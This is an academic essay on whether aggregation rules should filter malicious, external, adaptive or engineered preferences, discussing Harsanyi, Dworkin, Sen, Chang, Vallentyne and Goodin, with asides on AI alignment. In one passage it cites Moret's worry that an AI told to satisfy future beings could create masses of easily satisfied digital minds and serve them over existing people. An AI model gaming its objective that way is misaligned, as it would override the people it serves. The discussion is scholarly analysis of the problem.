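# Preference Laundering, Adaptive Preferences and the Case for Discounting Engineered Preferences

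## Counting preferences and filtering them first

Preference aggregation turns what many individuals want into one ranking or decision for the group. Electorates do it with ballots, economists do it when they judge a policy by how well it satisfies the people it affects, and some artificial intelligence researchers hope that a powerful machine will one day do it for humanity. Most aggregation rules take preferences as they are, but some philosophers and economists think that certain preferences are unfit to count and want to remove, correct or discount them before aggregation. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), calls this laundering preferences. The best-known candidates are preferences rooted in ill will, such as sadism or envy, and adaptive preferences, which people form because they have few options. A newer worry is engineered preferences,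 which somebody deliberately creates in a mind, perhaps to influence the result. Whether the arguments for discounting malicious or adaptive preferences also apply to engineered ones is much less settled.

### Utility and Harsanyi's average

A person has a preference when they would rather have one outcome than another. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. To make the numbers show the strength of preferences as well as their order, economists use a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built on gambles. The person's best outcome is given the value 1 and the worst the value 0. The value of an outcome in between depends on which gamble between the best and the worst the person finds exactly as good. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome, the outcome in between has a utility of 0.7.

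Critics complain that such numbers measure only a taste for gambling. The economist John Harsanyi replies, in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), that a gamble is evidence of how much a person cares about the prize. Suppose someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the stake, so the bet loses money on average. The sensible explanation is that winning matters to this person at least a thousand times as much as losing $5 does, perhaps because the money would cover the deposit on a badly needed car.

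An aggregation rule takes one such input from each person and returns a result for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that each rule is defined for a fixed set of individuals, so majority rule among two people and majority rule among three are, strictly speaking, different rules. Someone must therefore decide who is in the set before the theory can be applied.

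Harsanyi's own rule is that social utility equals the average of individual utilities. He gets there by asking what separates a moral judgment from a selfish one. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him a millionaire has expressed a personal preference. Suppose instead that he had to choose between capitalism and socialism with an equal chance of landing in any position in society, from the highest to the lowest. With n positions, each has probability 1/n, and a rational chooser maximises expected utility, which works out as

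W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

where u₁ is the utility of whoever holds the first position, and so on.

Harsanyi also derived the rule from axioms. These require every individual, and the person making the moral judgment, to have consistent preferences over gambles. They also include a principle of unanimity, under which the moral judge prefers A to B if at least one individual does and nobody prefers B to A. It follows that the judge's ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, with every weight above zero. A further axiom, that the judge treat individuals symmetrically, makes the weights equal. Without symmetry the weights can be unequal, but none can be zero, because a judge who gave someone no weight would sometimes have to go against a preference that nobody opposes.

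All this assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, held that such comparisons have no meaning. Harsanyi replied that people make them constantly, for instance when a family decides who most needs the last nut at the end of a trip. They imagine themselves in the other person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing. He conceded that no observation could verify the result. But the belief that other people have feelings, which few people give up, rests on the same unverifiable assumption that people are alike.

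Harsanyi used a separate principle to determine what goes into each u. He called it preference autonomy, and it holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the final test of what is good or bad for that person. To allow for mistakes, he distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or passing emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm, and Harsanyi wanted social utility to rest on these. An official who corrects for a factual error therefore still appeals to the person's own wants, not to the official's idea of a good life. However, preference autonomy concerns only what is good for a person, and does not determine how much that person's good should weigh against everybody else's.

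### Input filters and output filters

Goodin distinguishes two ways to stop nasty preferences from producing bad decisions. An output filter forbids certain results however the preferences add up. Constitutional rights are the standard example. A majority may want to silence a newspaper, but a right to free speech rules that out. An input filter excludes certain preferences before they are added up.

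Goodin points out that an output filter would not do the same job as an input filter, even if it were applied early. For example, in a town whose majority dislikes a minority living on its eastern edge, a right against expulsion removes only the option of expelling the minority. The council must still decide whether a new bus line should run east or west, and if it counts every preference, the majority's dislike will count in favor of the western route. An input filter would exclude the dislike from that decision too.

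Working examples of input filters are rare. Goodin's closest example is the rules of parliamentary debate. Members of the American Congress may not speak disparagingly about any state of the Union, and he would extend this rule to groups of citizens, so that a legislature would no longer officially consider racist reasons. He admits that this filter is imperfect, because representatives could still vote as their constituents wished, and a bill designed to hurt a minority could still pass as long as nobody gave the real reason on the floor.

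For anything more exact some notation helps. Write the filtered total as

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, or W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is the utility of person i and wᵢ is the weight that the rule gives to that person. With every weight equal to 1 this is the plain sum, and with every weight equal to 1/n it is Harsanyi's average.

A filter can change this total by deleting part of uᵢ, by correcting uᵢ, or by lowering wᵢ. Suppose the town is considering a park, and one resident, Anna, assigns it a utility of 10. Seven of those points come from expecting to use the park, and three from the pleasure of seeing a neighbour lose his view.

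- Deleting the spite leaves 7. Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences is a deletion of this sort.
- Correcting a mistake changes the number in a different place. If Anna expects a swimming pool and the plans include none, her own use might be worth only 1 to her, and her total falls to 4, spite included.
- Halving her weight makes her contribution 5. It also halves her contribution to every other question that the town settles in this way, including those on which she has no spite and has made no mistake.

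Lowering a person's weight is thus the crudest of these methods. It is also the easiest to disguise, because utility has no natural unit. Halving Anna's weight has the same effect as halving all her utilities, so an official who decides how to compare her wants with other people's is in effect choosing a weight for her.

The designer of a filter also needs grounds for singling out a preference. In the literature, these grounds are the preference's content, its history, and its fit with the rest of what the person wants. On content, Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who does not wish to read a certain book, but wishes even more strongly that a Ms B should not read it; one might count his wish about his own reading and ignore his wish about hers. On history, they observe that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, so the absence of that desire is poor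 evidence that freedom is worth little to the person. The literature on adaptive preferences starts from cases like this. On fit, Goodin argues that when a smoker craves cigarettes but also wishes to be rid of the craving, an official who ignores the craving is serving the smoker's own preferences. Any of these grounds might justify deleting a preference, correcting it, or merely trusting it less.

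The theory of rational choice supplies none of these grounds. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* as a criticism of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They argue that the field mostly treats those values as preferences to be matched or added up. Expected utility theory describes how an agent can satisfy its preferences and requires them to be consistent, but it gives no guidance on where preferences should come from or which are acceptable. A sadist with consistent preferences would meet its requirements.

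Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that the gap has practical effects. Developers commonly train language models on many paid raters' judgments about which of two answers is better, and weight every rater equally. If most raters do not notice a certain kind of slur, the trained system will not avoid it. One remedy Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss is to choose raters from among the people the slur would hurt, which in the notation above means raising some weights and lowering others. Their larger proposal is to give up aggregate preference as the target and have AI systems follow norms that the affected parties negotiate for each use. That would move the dispute about unfit preferences into the negotiation, where somebody would still have to decide who takes part.

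### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, so far as their idealised wishes agree. In his simplest example, a man named Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him. The proposal takes Harsanyi's correction of uᵢ much further, since the machine would model years of learning and reflection as well as missing facts. It would also take into account how strong and clear each wish is, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent. Before the machine can begin, someone must tell it whose wishes to extrapolate, and this set of minds is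 called the extrapolation base.

Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the wishes of everyone now alive, who could later choose to include others, such as chimpanzees. His later account on Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, defends this choice partly as fair and partly as a bargain. Living people are the ones who can object to the project or withdraw their support, and rivals might agree on "everyone alive" without a fight. A commenter on the page objected that other schemes are just as defensible, such as weighting people by present influence, weighting every human who has ever lived equally, or giving weight to future generations. The philosopher Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that leaving out animals and future digital minds is unjustified, just as extrapolating only men's wishes would be. All parties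 accept that the designers must choose whom to include at the start, since extrapolation improves only the wishes of those already included.

### Sixty against forty

In a simple example, a hundred people must choose between A and B. Sixty want A and forty want B. All care equally, so each gets a utility of 1 if their preferred option wins and 0 if it loses. When stakes are equal, majority rule and the sum of utilities always give the same result, and A wins by 60 to 40. Before the count, B's supporters create fifty new minds that each want B as strongly as everyone else wants their preferred option, so B now leads by 90 to 60.

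| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total, original 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Average, original 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Total, with 50 new minds | 60 | 90 |
| Average, with 50 new minds | 0.40 | 0.60 |

None of the original hundred has changed their mind. Twenty-one new minds would have been enough.

Averaging does not help, because the same 150 minds exist whichever option wins, so both totals are divided by 150 and their order stays the same. Harsanyi preferred the average to the sum because the two can rank policies differently when a policy changes how many people there will be, and he thought the average gave far better results in those cases. But even if the hundred had used the average beforehand to judge whether the fifty should exist at all, it would have given them little protection. Creating no one and choosing A gives an average of 60/100, or 0.6. Creating fifty minds and choosing B gives 90/150,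 which is also 0.6. With a fifty-first mind, the average would have favoured creating the new minds.

Moret describes a related problem. An AI instructed to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts could create huge numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes, and then serve those minds instead of the people and animals that already exist. He proposes that the AI consult only the beings that exist when it makes a decision, and include new ones once they exist. This removes the AI's own motive to inflate the count, but it doesn't address B's supporters, whose fifty minds already exist when the count begins.

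If each new mind has weight w, B's new total is 40 + 50w, and A wins again if w is below 0.4. Giving the new minds less weight than other voters would break anonymity, the condition in social choice theory that swapping two voters' ballots never changes the result. Deleting the new minds' preference between A and B, while counting everything else they want, would restore 60 to 40. Correcting their preference would change nothing if they would still want B when they knew every fact, and a careful designer would have made sure of that.

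## Excluding malicious and external preferences

The case for filtering out ill will usually starts with invented examples. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells one by the economist Amartya Sen. In a society of two people, the government can raise the poorer person's utility either by taxing the richer person and handing over the money, or by letting the poorer person, who is a sadist, torture the richer one. Sen stipulates that each person ends up with the same utility either way. If their utilities start at 4 and 10, for example, both policies might change them to 7 and 8. Anyone who judges by utilities alone must then call torture exactly as good as redistribution.

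Sen calls judging by utilities alone welfarism. Utilitarianism is the version that adds the utilities up, and Sen and Williams complain that it treats people much as an analyst of national petrol consumption treats petrol tanks, interested only in their contents. Sen denies that the sadist's joy in torturing must carry the same weight as an equal joy in food, shelter or liberty, though he does not dispute that the sadist enjoys himself or that enjoyment usually matters.

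The philosopher Bernard Williams describes a majority so prejudiced against a minority that they find even the knowledge of its presence very disagreeable. Expelling the minority would hurt its members badly, but if they are few and the prejudice is severe, it may still increase total utility. Most people would not accept the majority's relief as a justification, whatever the numbers. Williams therefore asks whether utilitarians should count such discomfort at all.

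### Harsanyi's argument from goodwill

Harsanyi, a utilitarian, agreed that the torturer's pleasure should not count. His argument takes up only a few lines of his essay in Sen and Williams's volume, and the third step below is implicit.

1. Utilitarians have a duty to help other people get what they want because of a general goodwill and sympathy towards them.
2. No amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of sadism, ill will or malice.
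3. If nobody has any duty to help satisfy a preference, it has no place in social utility.
4. Social utility must therefore leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

For Harsanyi, the sadist remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". Only his hostile preferences are excluded, so his need for food or medicine counts as much as anyone else's.

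Correcting people's mistakes would not remove every antisocial preference. Someone who hates a neighbour because of a false rumour may stop once they learn the truth, but Harsanyi allows that an antisocial preference may be one of a person's true preferences.

The exclusion is compatible with preference autonomy, Harsanyi's principle that a person's own wants decide what is good for that person. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, whom Chang quotes, gives a good argument for this. An official who ignores a malicious wish is saying only that the wish has no claim on the rest of society, not that satisfying it would be bad for the person. For the same reason, the exclusion is not paternalistic. The political theorist Álvaro de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, instead treats the exclusion as a first qualification of the principle.

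The exclusion fits less well with Harsanyi's two arguments for averaging utilities. Someone with an equal chance of landing in any position might turn out to be the sadist and enjoy the torture, so they have a reason to count the sadist's pleasure. The legal scholar Eric Rakowski has similarly objected that a utilitarianism that excludes external preferences abandons the idea that motivated it. Chang answers that this depends on which idea one starts from. An ideal observer with equal concern for everybody would have no reason to give weight to a wish that denies equal concern.

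Harsanyi's axioms raise a similar difficulty. Suppose an envious man would enjoy reading a false report of a rival's bankruptcy, the rival will never hear of it, and nobody else cares. The unanimity axiom implies that it is better if he reads the report, since he wants to and nobody prefers otherwise, but a sum of utilities that excludes envy is the same either way. The axiom is consistent with this exclusion only if it applies to preferences after the envious ones have been removed. The premise about goodwill is therefore an addition to Harsanyi's theory, and a reader could accept all the mathematics and still reject the exclusion.

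Harsanyi also gives no exact test for ill will. He excludes resentment, but a tenant may resent a landlord who has cheated her, and her resentment seems different from envy. He mentions Leonard Nelson, a German philosopher who wanted to disregard all illegitimate interests, and admits that Nelson gave no clear criterion for them. He writes that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward. Economists who leave criminals' gains out of social welfare need a similar test.

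### Smart, Hare and the size of the majority

Other utilitarians think no filter is necessary. J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. On this view, people find sadists repugnant because sadists in our world invariably do harm, which a utilitarian already counts as the victim's loss.

R. M. Hare defended the same position by attacking the examples used against it. He conceded that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had desires that strong, and called such cases fantastic. He argued that ordinary moral principles have to be simple enough to teach and to use under stress, and that they suit the situations people actually meet. In his view, a clash between these principles and utilitarianism in a bizarre case therefore does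 not show that utilitarianism is wrong.

Chang replies that the example does not need a fantastic desire, because numbers can replace intensity. Suppose that N people each gain g from an expulsion and M people each lose ℓ. The expulsion raises total utility whenever

N × g > M × ℓ, or N / M > ℓ / g

If each victim loses a thousand times as much as each bigot gains, expulsion increases total preference satisfaction once the bigots outnumber the victims by more than a thousand to one. A single family in a hostile city could face that ratio. Harsanyi accepted that a sum that excludes no preferences would justify even genocide at some ratio.

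The same inequality shows why Chang wants to exclude these preferences entirely rather than discount them. If an official counts the bigots' satisfaction at one hundredth of its strength, the required ratio rises from 1,000:1 to 100,000:1. A large enough majority would still win, and it would reach that size sooner if somebody could create new supporters at will. Only a weight of zero removes the threshold. It does not guarantee a decent result, however, because it removes only the hostile motive. If the majority also wants the minority's houses, that wish is about the majority's own possessions and stays in the sum.

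Hare's appeal to the limits of ordinary moral thinking also has a gap, because he shows that intuitions could be wrong about strange cases but not that they are wrong about these. He trusts what people would conclude if they thought at leisure with full knowledge of the facts. Chang argues that if people still refuse to count the torturer's joy after such thought, nobody can dismiss their refusal as a crude rule left over from childhood.

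In more ordinary cases, xenophobia could tip a close decision about an immigration limit or a trade barrier if officials count its satisfaction as a benefit. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), where it held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court said that private prejudice might be beyond the law's reach, but that the law could not give effect to it. This is close to a working input filter, since the Court excluded one reason from the decision and left the question of the child's welfare open.

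Hare and the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell add that people's preferences can change, so a policy of frustrating prejudice may raise utility in the long run. That may often be true, but the argument makes the wrongness of an expulsion depend on whether the majority will get over its hatred. Chang finds this no more plausible than making the wrongness depend on the ratio.

### Dworkin's wider exclusion

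People can want to interfere with others without wishing them ill. In 1979 a British committee on obscenity, chaired by Williams, considered the distress some people feel at the mere thought of what others read or watch. The committee refused to treat this distress as a ground for coercion. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin quotes its reason, that anyone who accepted such a ground "would be denying any substantive individual liberty at all".

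Dworkin had already proposed a general rule of this kind in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he argued that the only defensible utilitarianism would count personal preferences and ignore all external ones. A personal preference concerns one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, while an external preference concerns what other people should get. A white applicant who wants a law school to exclude black applicants because his own chances would improve has a personal preference. If he wants it because he despises black people or disapproves of racial mixing, his preference is external. Someone who bears black people no ill will but takes more pleasure in the success of other whites also has an external preference.

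Dworkin's first argument was that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Suppose that Ann and Ben compete for a scholarship worth 10 to either of them. Five strangers share Ann's religion, and each would get 1 from seeing her win. Ben loses, 15 to 10, because fewer people care about him. Dworkin thought that this corrupts the equality that makes utilitarianism attractive, because it makes a person's chances depend on others' respect or affection for him.

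H. L. A. Hart, also a legal philosopher, replied that leaving out the strangers' preferences is undercounting. Each stranger has one preference about the scholarship, and the sum includes it once, so excluding it denies the strangers the equal concern that Dworkin wants for Ben. Hart is right about the arithmetic. The five points seem to count Ann twice only if one has already decided that the strangers' wishes should not count, which is why Chang says that the phrase "double counting" begs the question. Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

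Dworkin's fuller argument concerns another Nazi, who wants more of Aryans' preferences satisfied, and fewer of Jews', because of who they are. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences should count equally. The Nazi's preference is a view about how to weigh preferences, and it contradicts the utilitarian one. Dworkin concludes that a utilitarian official cannot be neutral towards the Nazi's view, as she might be towards a taste for opera, but must regard it as false and should try to defeat it.

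Chang thinks this proves less than Dworkin claims. An official can, without strict contradiction, believe that a theory is false and still count its followers' wish to see it put into practice. Kaplow and Shavell do this when they count people's "tastes for fairness" although they reject fairness as a standard for judging policy. But the position is awkward, since the official becomes partly a pollster and may sacrifice some people's own interests to opinions she considers baseless, simply because those opinions are popular.

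Taken literally, the argument would also exclude the wrong preferences. It would rule out every political view that competes with utilitarianism, including egalitarian ones such as John Rawls's theory of justice, but would miss ordinary favouritism, because the man who is more pleased by the success of other whites need not hold any theory. Chang therefore bases the exclusion on whether a preference shows unequal concern for people. Utilitarians add up preferences in order to treat everybody's interests impartially, and counting a preference that itself favours some people over others would make the result partial. This reason applies to malice, racist doctrine and tribal sympathy.

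In 1982, Harsanyi still counted people's special concern for family and friends among the personal preferences that make up social utility. By 1988, he agreed with Dworkin that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests excluding all external preferences, even benevolent ones. A sick child with a large, devoted family would then have no greater claim to treatment than an equally sick orphan, but the family's wish for the child to live would be given no weight.

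It is also hard to say which preferences are external. If "goods" include the satisfaction of knowing that others live as one would like, every external preference becomes a personal one. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have a narrower meaning in mind, perhaps a person's own sensory or physical experiences. Even that may not be narrow enough, because Williams's majority find the minority's presence unpleasant, and unpleasantness is an experience. To exclude their preference, one has to consider what causes the feeling as well as who has it.

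Dworkin did not expect officials to separate personal from external preferences, because they can tell from a ballot that a voter wants a ban but not how much of the wish is personal. He therefore defended rights, such as free expression and free choice in sexual relations, as protection against decisions that external preferences have probably determined. Such rights limit the outcome because nobody can exclude the external preferences beforehand. De Vita describes a charter of rights, perhaps with judicial review, as the classical liberal way to deal with offensive preferences. Kaplow and Shavell also accept rights, but as a restraint on officials who cannot be trusted to maximise welfare. Chang considers this too weak, because an official who faithfully maximised a total that included prejudice would also be dangerous.

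### The ascetic and the recycler

Dworkin extended his exclusion to some choices people make about their own lives. An ascetic may want to consume less so that others can have more. Dworkin called such a preference "parasitic upon external preferences" and would not count it. Chang objects that applying this exclusion strictly would give planners a reason to correct people's consciences.

An environmentalist spends an hour a week sorting rubbish. The tedium lowers her welfare by 2, and the satisfaction of acting on her convictions raises it by 5, so she is better off by 3. A planner who excludes the satisfaction because it comes from a moral view would conclude that the hour makes her worse off by 2. Leaving aside the sorting's effects on others, the planner should then try to stop her, even by coercion if that takes few enough resources. Kaplow and Shavell make a similar point about opera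 singers. If one sings for the fee and another sings mainly because she loves to please an audience, the theory would let only the first perform.

Chang does not believe that Dworkin wanted any of this, and he proposes narrowing the exclusion. Moral and religious convictions would count when they shape what people want for themselves, but not when they concern how others should live. A person's moral wish not to encounter pornography would be a legitimate reason to restrict its public display, but the same person's wish that nobody read it at home would not count. Under this narrower rule, the ascetic, the recycler and the Catholic who eats fish on Fridays out of duty would all keep their full utility.

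### When everyone prefers what the filter rejects

Even the narrower rule can leave everybody worse off by their own standards. The best-known example comes from a 1970 article by Sen. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, a prude and a lewd man. The prude does not want to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would rather have the prude read it and be uncomfortable. The following numbers fit these preferences. "Own reading" covers what each feels about reading or not reading the book himself, and "all preferences" adds what he feels about the other.

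| | Own reading: prude | Own reading: lewd man | Total | All preferences: prude | All preferences: lewd man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd man reads | 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prude reads | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

A planner who counts only personal preferences gives the book to the lewd man, for a filtered total of 2. Yet both men would rather the prude read it, since the prude gets −2 instead of −4 and the lewd man gets 4 instead of 2. The planner has therefore broken the weak Pareto principle, which says that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. This principle is weaker than Harsanyi's unanimity axiom, and few economists would give it up.

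Sen put the conflict in terms of rights. If each man may decide about his own reading, then "lewd man reads" must rank above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "prude reads". But both men prefer "prude reads" to "lewd man reads", so the ranking is circular and no option is best. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle must sometimes give way to liberty.

Kaplow and Shavell drew the opposite and much broader conclusion. They argue that any standard of social welfare that depends on anything besides individual utilities will sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off. A filter on external preferences is such a standard because it gives those preferences a different weight from the one their holders give them.

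Sen's two-person society shows how Kaplow and Shavell's proof works. Redistribution and torture both lead to utilities of 7 and 8, but a fair-minded judge ranks redistribution higher. If the torture option also includes a small gift for each person, the utilities rise to 7.01 and 8.01. Kaplow and Shavell assume that social welfare changes continuously, so a small enough gift raises it only slightly, and torture with the gift still ranks below redistribution. But both people, including the victim, now prefer torture with the gift, so a judge who sticks to the ranking makes them both worse off for the sake of fairness.

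Chang answers that unanimous preferences can override fairness. He builds on the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who suggested that the prude and the lewd man should be free to trade their rights. In Chang's version, each person has a right to the outcome that is best by the fairness standard, but everyone together may exchange it for one they all prefer. Where they disagree, the filter applies in full. This theory is not continuous, because torture with the gift jumps above redistribution in the ranking as soon as everyone prefers it. Chang sees no reason why a theory of social welfare must be continuous, and would give up continuity before fairness or the Pareto principle.

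Kaplow and Shavell find such jumps odd. If a reform benefits everybody, one person by only a penny, fairness is irrelevant, but if that person loses a penny instead, fairness may block the reform. Chang replies that the two cases differ in kind, because people need a legitimate reason to ask someone for even a slight sacrifice but have nothing to justify when nobody loses. His point about reasons is persuasive, since Harsanyi and Dworkin both defended their filters by pointing to people who would suffer from the excluded preferences.

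The conflict is also rarer than one might expect from the proof. Kaplow and Shavell count tastes for fairness as part of utility, so one person who prefers the fair outcome on principle is enough to prevent unanimity. Two readers may well agree on something that a filter forbids, but in a country of millions someone will nearly always object.

### Disco and opera

The philosopher Peter Vallentyne (1991) offers a related compromise in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*. He calls welfare unauthorized if it comes from a source that a moral theory rejects, such as malice. Authorized welfare is what remains after the theory removes such sources from a person's utility function, and full welfare is all the welfare the person gets. In his examples, Robert can play either disco or opera for himself and Maria. Robert likes both equally, while Maria likes only disco. Robert is also malicious and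 enjoys making Maria listen to music she dislikes. In the second case, Maria has an unauthorized preference too, a meddlesome wish for Robert to listen to opera.

| | Authorized: Robert | Authorized: Maria | Total | Full: Robert | Full: Maria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Case 1: opera | 60 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Case 2: disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
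| Case 2: opera | 60 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 70 | 190 |

In the first case the full totals are equal, so an ordinary utilitarian would allow Robert to play opera. But Maria would then lose 60 only because Robert enjoys her displeasure, so Vallentyne thinks disco is the right choice. In the second case, excluding unauthorized welfare completely would again require disco, by 120 to 60, although opera is better for both of them. Vallentyne therefore wants a rule that counts unauthorized welfare but does not let it hurt anybody. For a utilitarian, the rule has three steps.

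1. Find the option with the highest authorized total. If several tie, keep them all.
2. Add every other option that gives each person at least as much full welfare as one of those options does.
3. From this shortlist, choose the option with the highest full total.

Disco has the highest authorized total in both cases. In the first, opera would take Maria from 60 to 0, so it is not shortlisted and disco wins. In the second, opera gives Robert 120 and Maria 70, both more than the 60 each gets from disco, so it is shortlisted and wins by 190 to 120. Vallentyne then adds jazz. Neither of them likes it, but it gives Robert 50, and it gives Maria 150 because she so enjoys making him listen to it. Jazz has the highest full total, 200, but it is not shortlisted because Robert would get less than his 60 from disco, so opera still wins.

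Vallentyne's rule protects people from ill will a little less than Chang's does. In one of Chang's examples, the prude and the lewd man must also divide a fixed sum of money, and the lewd man wants the prude to have less of it. Once both have agreed that the prude will read the book, Chang returns to the fairness standard and splits the money equally. Vallentyne would choose by full welfare at that stage, so the lewd man's malice could still reduce the prude's share until the prude was no better off than under the original fair outcome.

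Vallentyne's rule is hardest to accept when a great many people would each gain a lot and one person would lose a little. The rule forbids the change whatever the numbers, as does Chang's full exclusion. Vallentyne replies that the crowd's extra gains come from envy, racism and the like, and seem less important once one pictures them in detail. Besides, in practice the crowd could almost always compensate the person who loses. Everyone would then be at least as well off as before, so the rule would allow the change.

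Vallentyne applies the same rule to people who care too much. In another example, Robert's and Maria's tastes in classical music contain no ill will, but Maria's feelings are about ten times as strong as the theory considers appropriate. Bach has the highest full total, 650 against 610 for Beethoven, and almost all of it comes from Maria. Beethoven has the highest authorized total, and Robert would get only 50 from Bach but 60 from Beethoven, so the rule selects Beethoven. Vallentyne says only that the rule would work if there were a valid standard for how intensely people may care. Such a standard would be much more dangerous than a ban on malice, because officials could use it against any passionate minority, even one whose wishes were harmless.

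Both compromises also make the choice depend on which options are available. Vallentyne imagines three people who care only about how much more money they have than whoever has least. They can receive $60 each, or $60, $40 and $30, or $40, $40 and $70. The cleaned-up utilities are the dollar amounts themselves, so the equal split has the highest authorized total, 180. It gives nobody any full welfare, since nobody is ahead, so all three options reach the shortlist. The second then wins with a full welfare total of 30 + 10 + 0 = 40, against 30 for the third. But if the equal split is unavailable, the third option has the highest authorized total, 150 against 130. The last person would get 30 in full welfare from the third option and none from the second, so the second drops out and the third wins. Removing an option that would have lost anyway changes the winner, which gives whoever draws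 up the list some power over the result. Vallentyne accepts this, and thinks it reasonable that the sacrifice we may ask of a person should depend on the alternatives.

Every filter that deletes part of a utility has a more basic problem: there may be no single answer to what Robert's utility would be without the malice. Vallentyne concedes that the unauthorized parts of a person's wants may not separate neatly from the rest, and that several filtered versions might be equally good. He leaves each moral theory to specify its own method, and proposes to judge the method by the results of the theory as a whole.

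## Laundering preferences by a person's own standards

A theory that has to say what Robert's utility would be without his malice could base the answer on his other preferences. Goodin (1995) takes this approach in *Laundering preferences*, a chapter he first published in 1986. He thinks critics of utilitarianism give up on utility too soon when they conclude, as they usually do, from cases like Sen's sadist that victims need rights. A bare preference ranking leaves out why people want things, what else they want, and whether their wants conflict. If this information includes a reason to ignore one of Robert's preferences, an official can ignore it without relying on anybody else's idea of a good life.

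### Five grounds for ignoring a preference

People's choices do not always reflect their preferences. People may choose without knowing the facts or what they will want later, and the way a question is presented affects their choices. A household may pick the more expensive of two electricity tariffs because the price lists are confusing, and an official would be wrong to conclude that it wanted to pay more.

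People may also agree to stop meddling. Suppose two neighbours belong to different churches. Each would gain 1 if the other's church closed and lose 3 if his own did. If both get their way, each ends up 2 worse off than if they had left each other alone. Their own preferences therefore give both a reason to accept a rule that disregards anyone's wish to close a church. Goodin allows the agreement to be implicit or even hypothetical, which makes it somewhat harder to claim that the agreement is the person's own. Sen's prude and lewd man would also refuse such a rule, since both prefer the result of their meddling, and a secure majority has little reason to bargain with a small minority. Goodin concedes that when majorities do tolerate rules protecting such minorities, the explanation must be moral principle.

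Some people have explicit preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may wish to be rid of his craving, and a man may be ashamed of a prejudice he picked up as a child. An official who ignores that prejudice is following the man's own judgment of it. But if preferences differ only in strength, it is hard to see why a weak wish to be rid of a craving should outweigh a strong craving. Goodin answers that the wish may matter more to the person's self-respect, or that what people value can differ from what moves them. Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on more than how strongly people want things. And if a bigot is proud of his prejudice, the official can't appeal to the bigot's own standards to justify ignoring it.

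Other preferences about preferences are only implicit. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin) describes a driver who fully understands the risks of the road but does not bother to wear a seat belt. The driver's plans and commitments all depend on his staying healthy, so Dworkin expects the driver's calculations to contain an inconsistency. An official may then ignore the driver's reluctance for the sake of what the driver wants more deeply.

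Goodin's boldest example is a sadist. He starts from the social theorist Jon Elster's account of Hegel's master and slave. A master who treats his slave like cattle gets no satisfaction from the slave's recognition, much as a country would gain nothing if its own colony recognized it diplomatically. Similarly, Goodin argues, a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society grants the man greater dignity. If public policy gave the sadist's victims no more dignity than dogs, the extra pleasure would disappear. Goodin concludes that the sadist's wish to humiliate people implies a wish for public policy to respect them, and that the official should act on the implied wish.

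This is ingenious, but it covers few cases. The sadist might be happiest if the law respected everybody's dignity and made an exception for him. Someone who enjoys inflicting pain but does not care about humiliation needs no such recognition. The majority in Williams's example does not need it either, because they simply want the minority gone.

Goodin's last ground is independent of what Robert wants. A society that adds up preferences has some reason for doing so, and that reason may limit which preferences it can count. John Stuart Mill argued similarly against letting people sell themselves into slavery. If we respect people's choices because we respect their freedom, we have no grounds for respecting a choice to give it up. Goodin puts Harsanyi's argument from goodwill in the same class.

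This ground comes from the procedure for aggregating preferences, whereas the other four are internal to the person. It is also by far the most reliable against a sadist who is well informed, unashamed and too powerful to need a truce. Goodin admits that a society may want to exclude more than people's own preferences can justify, in which case it would have to appeal to ideals outside those preferences.

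### Why Goodin prefers filters to rights

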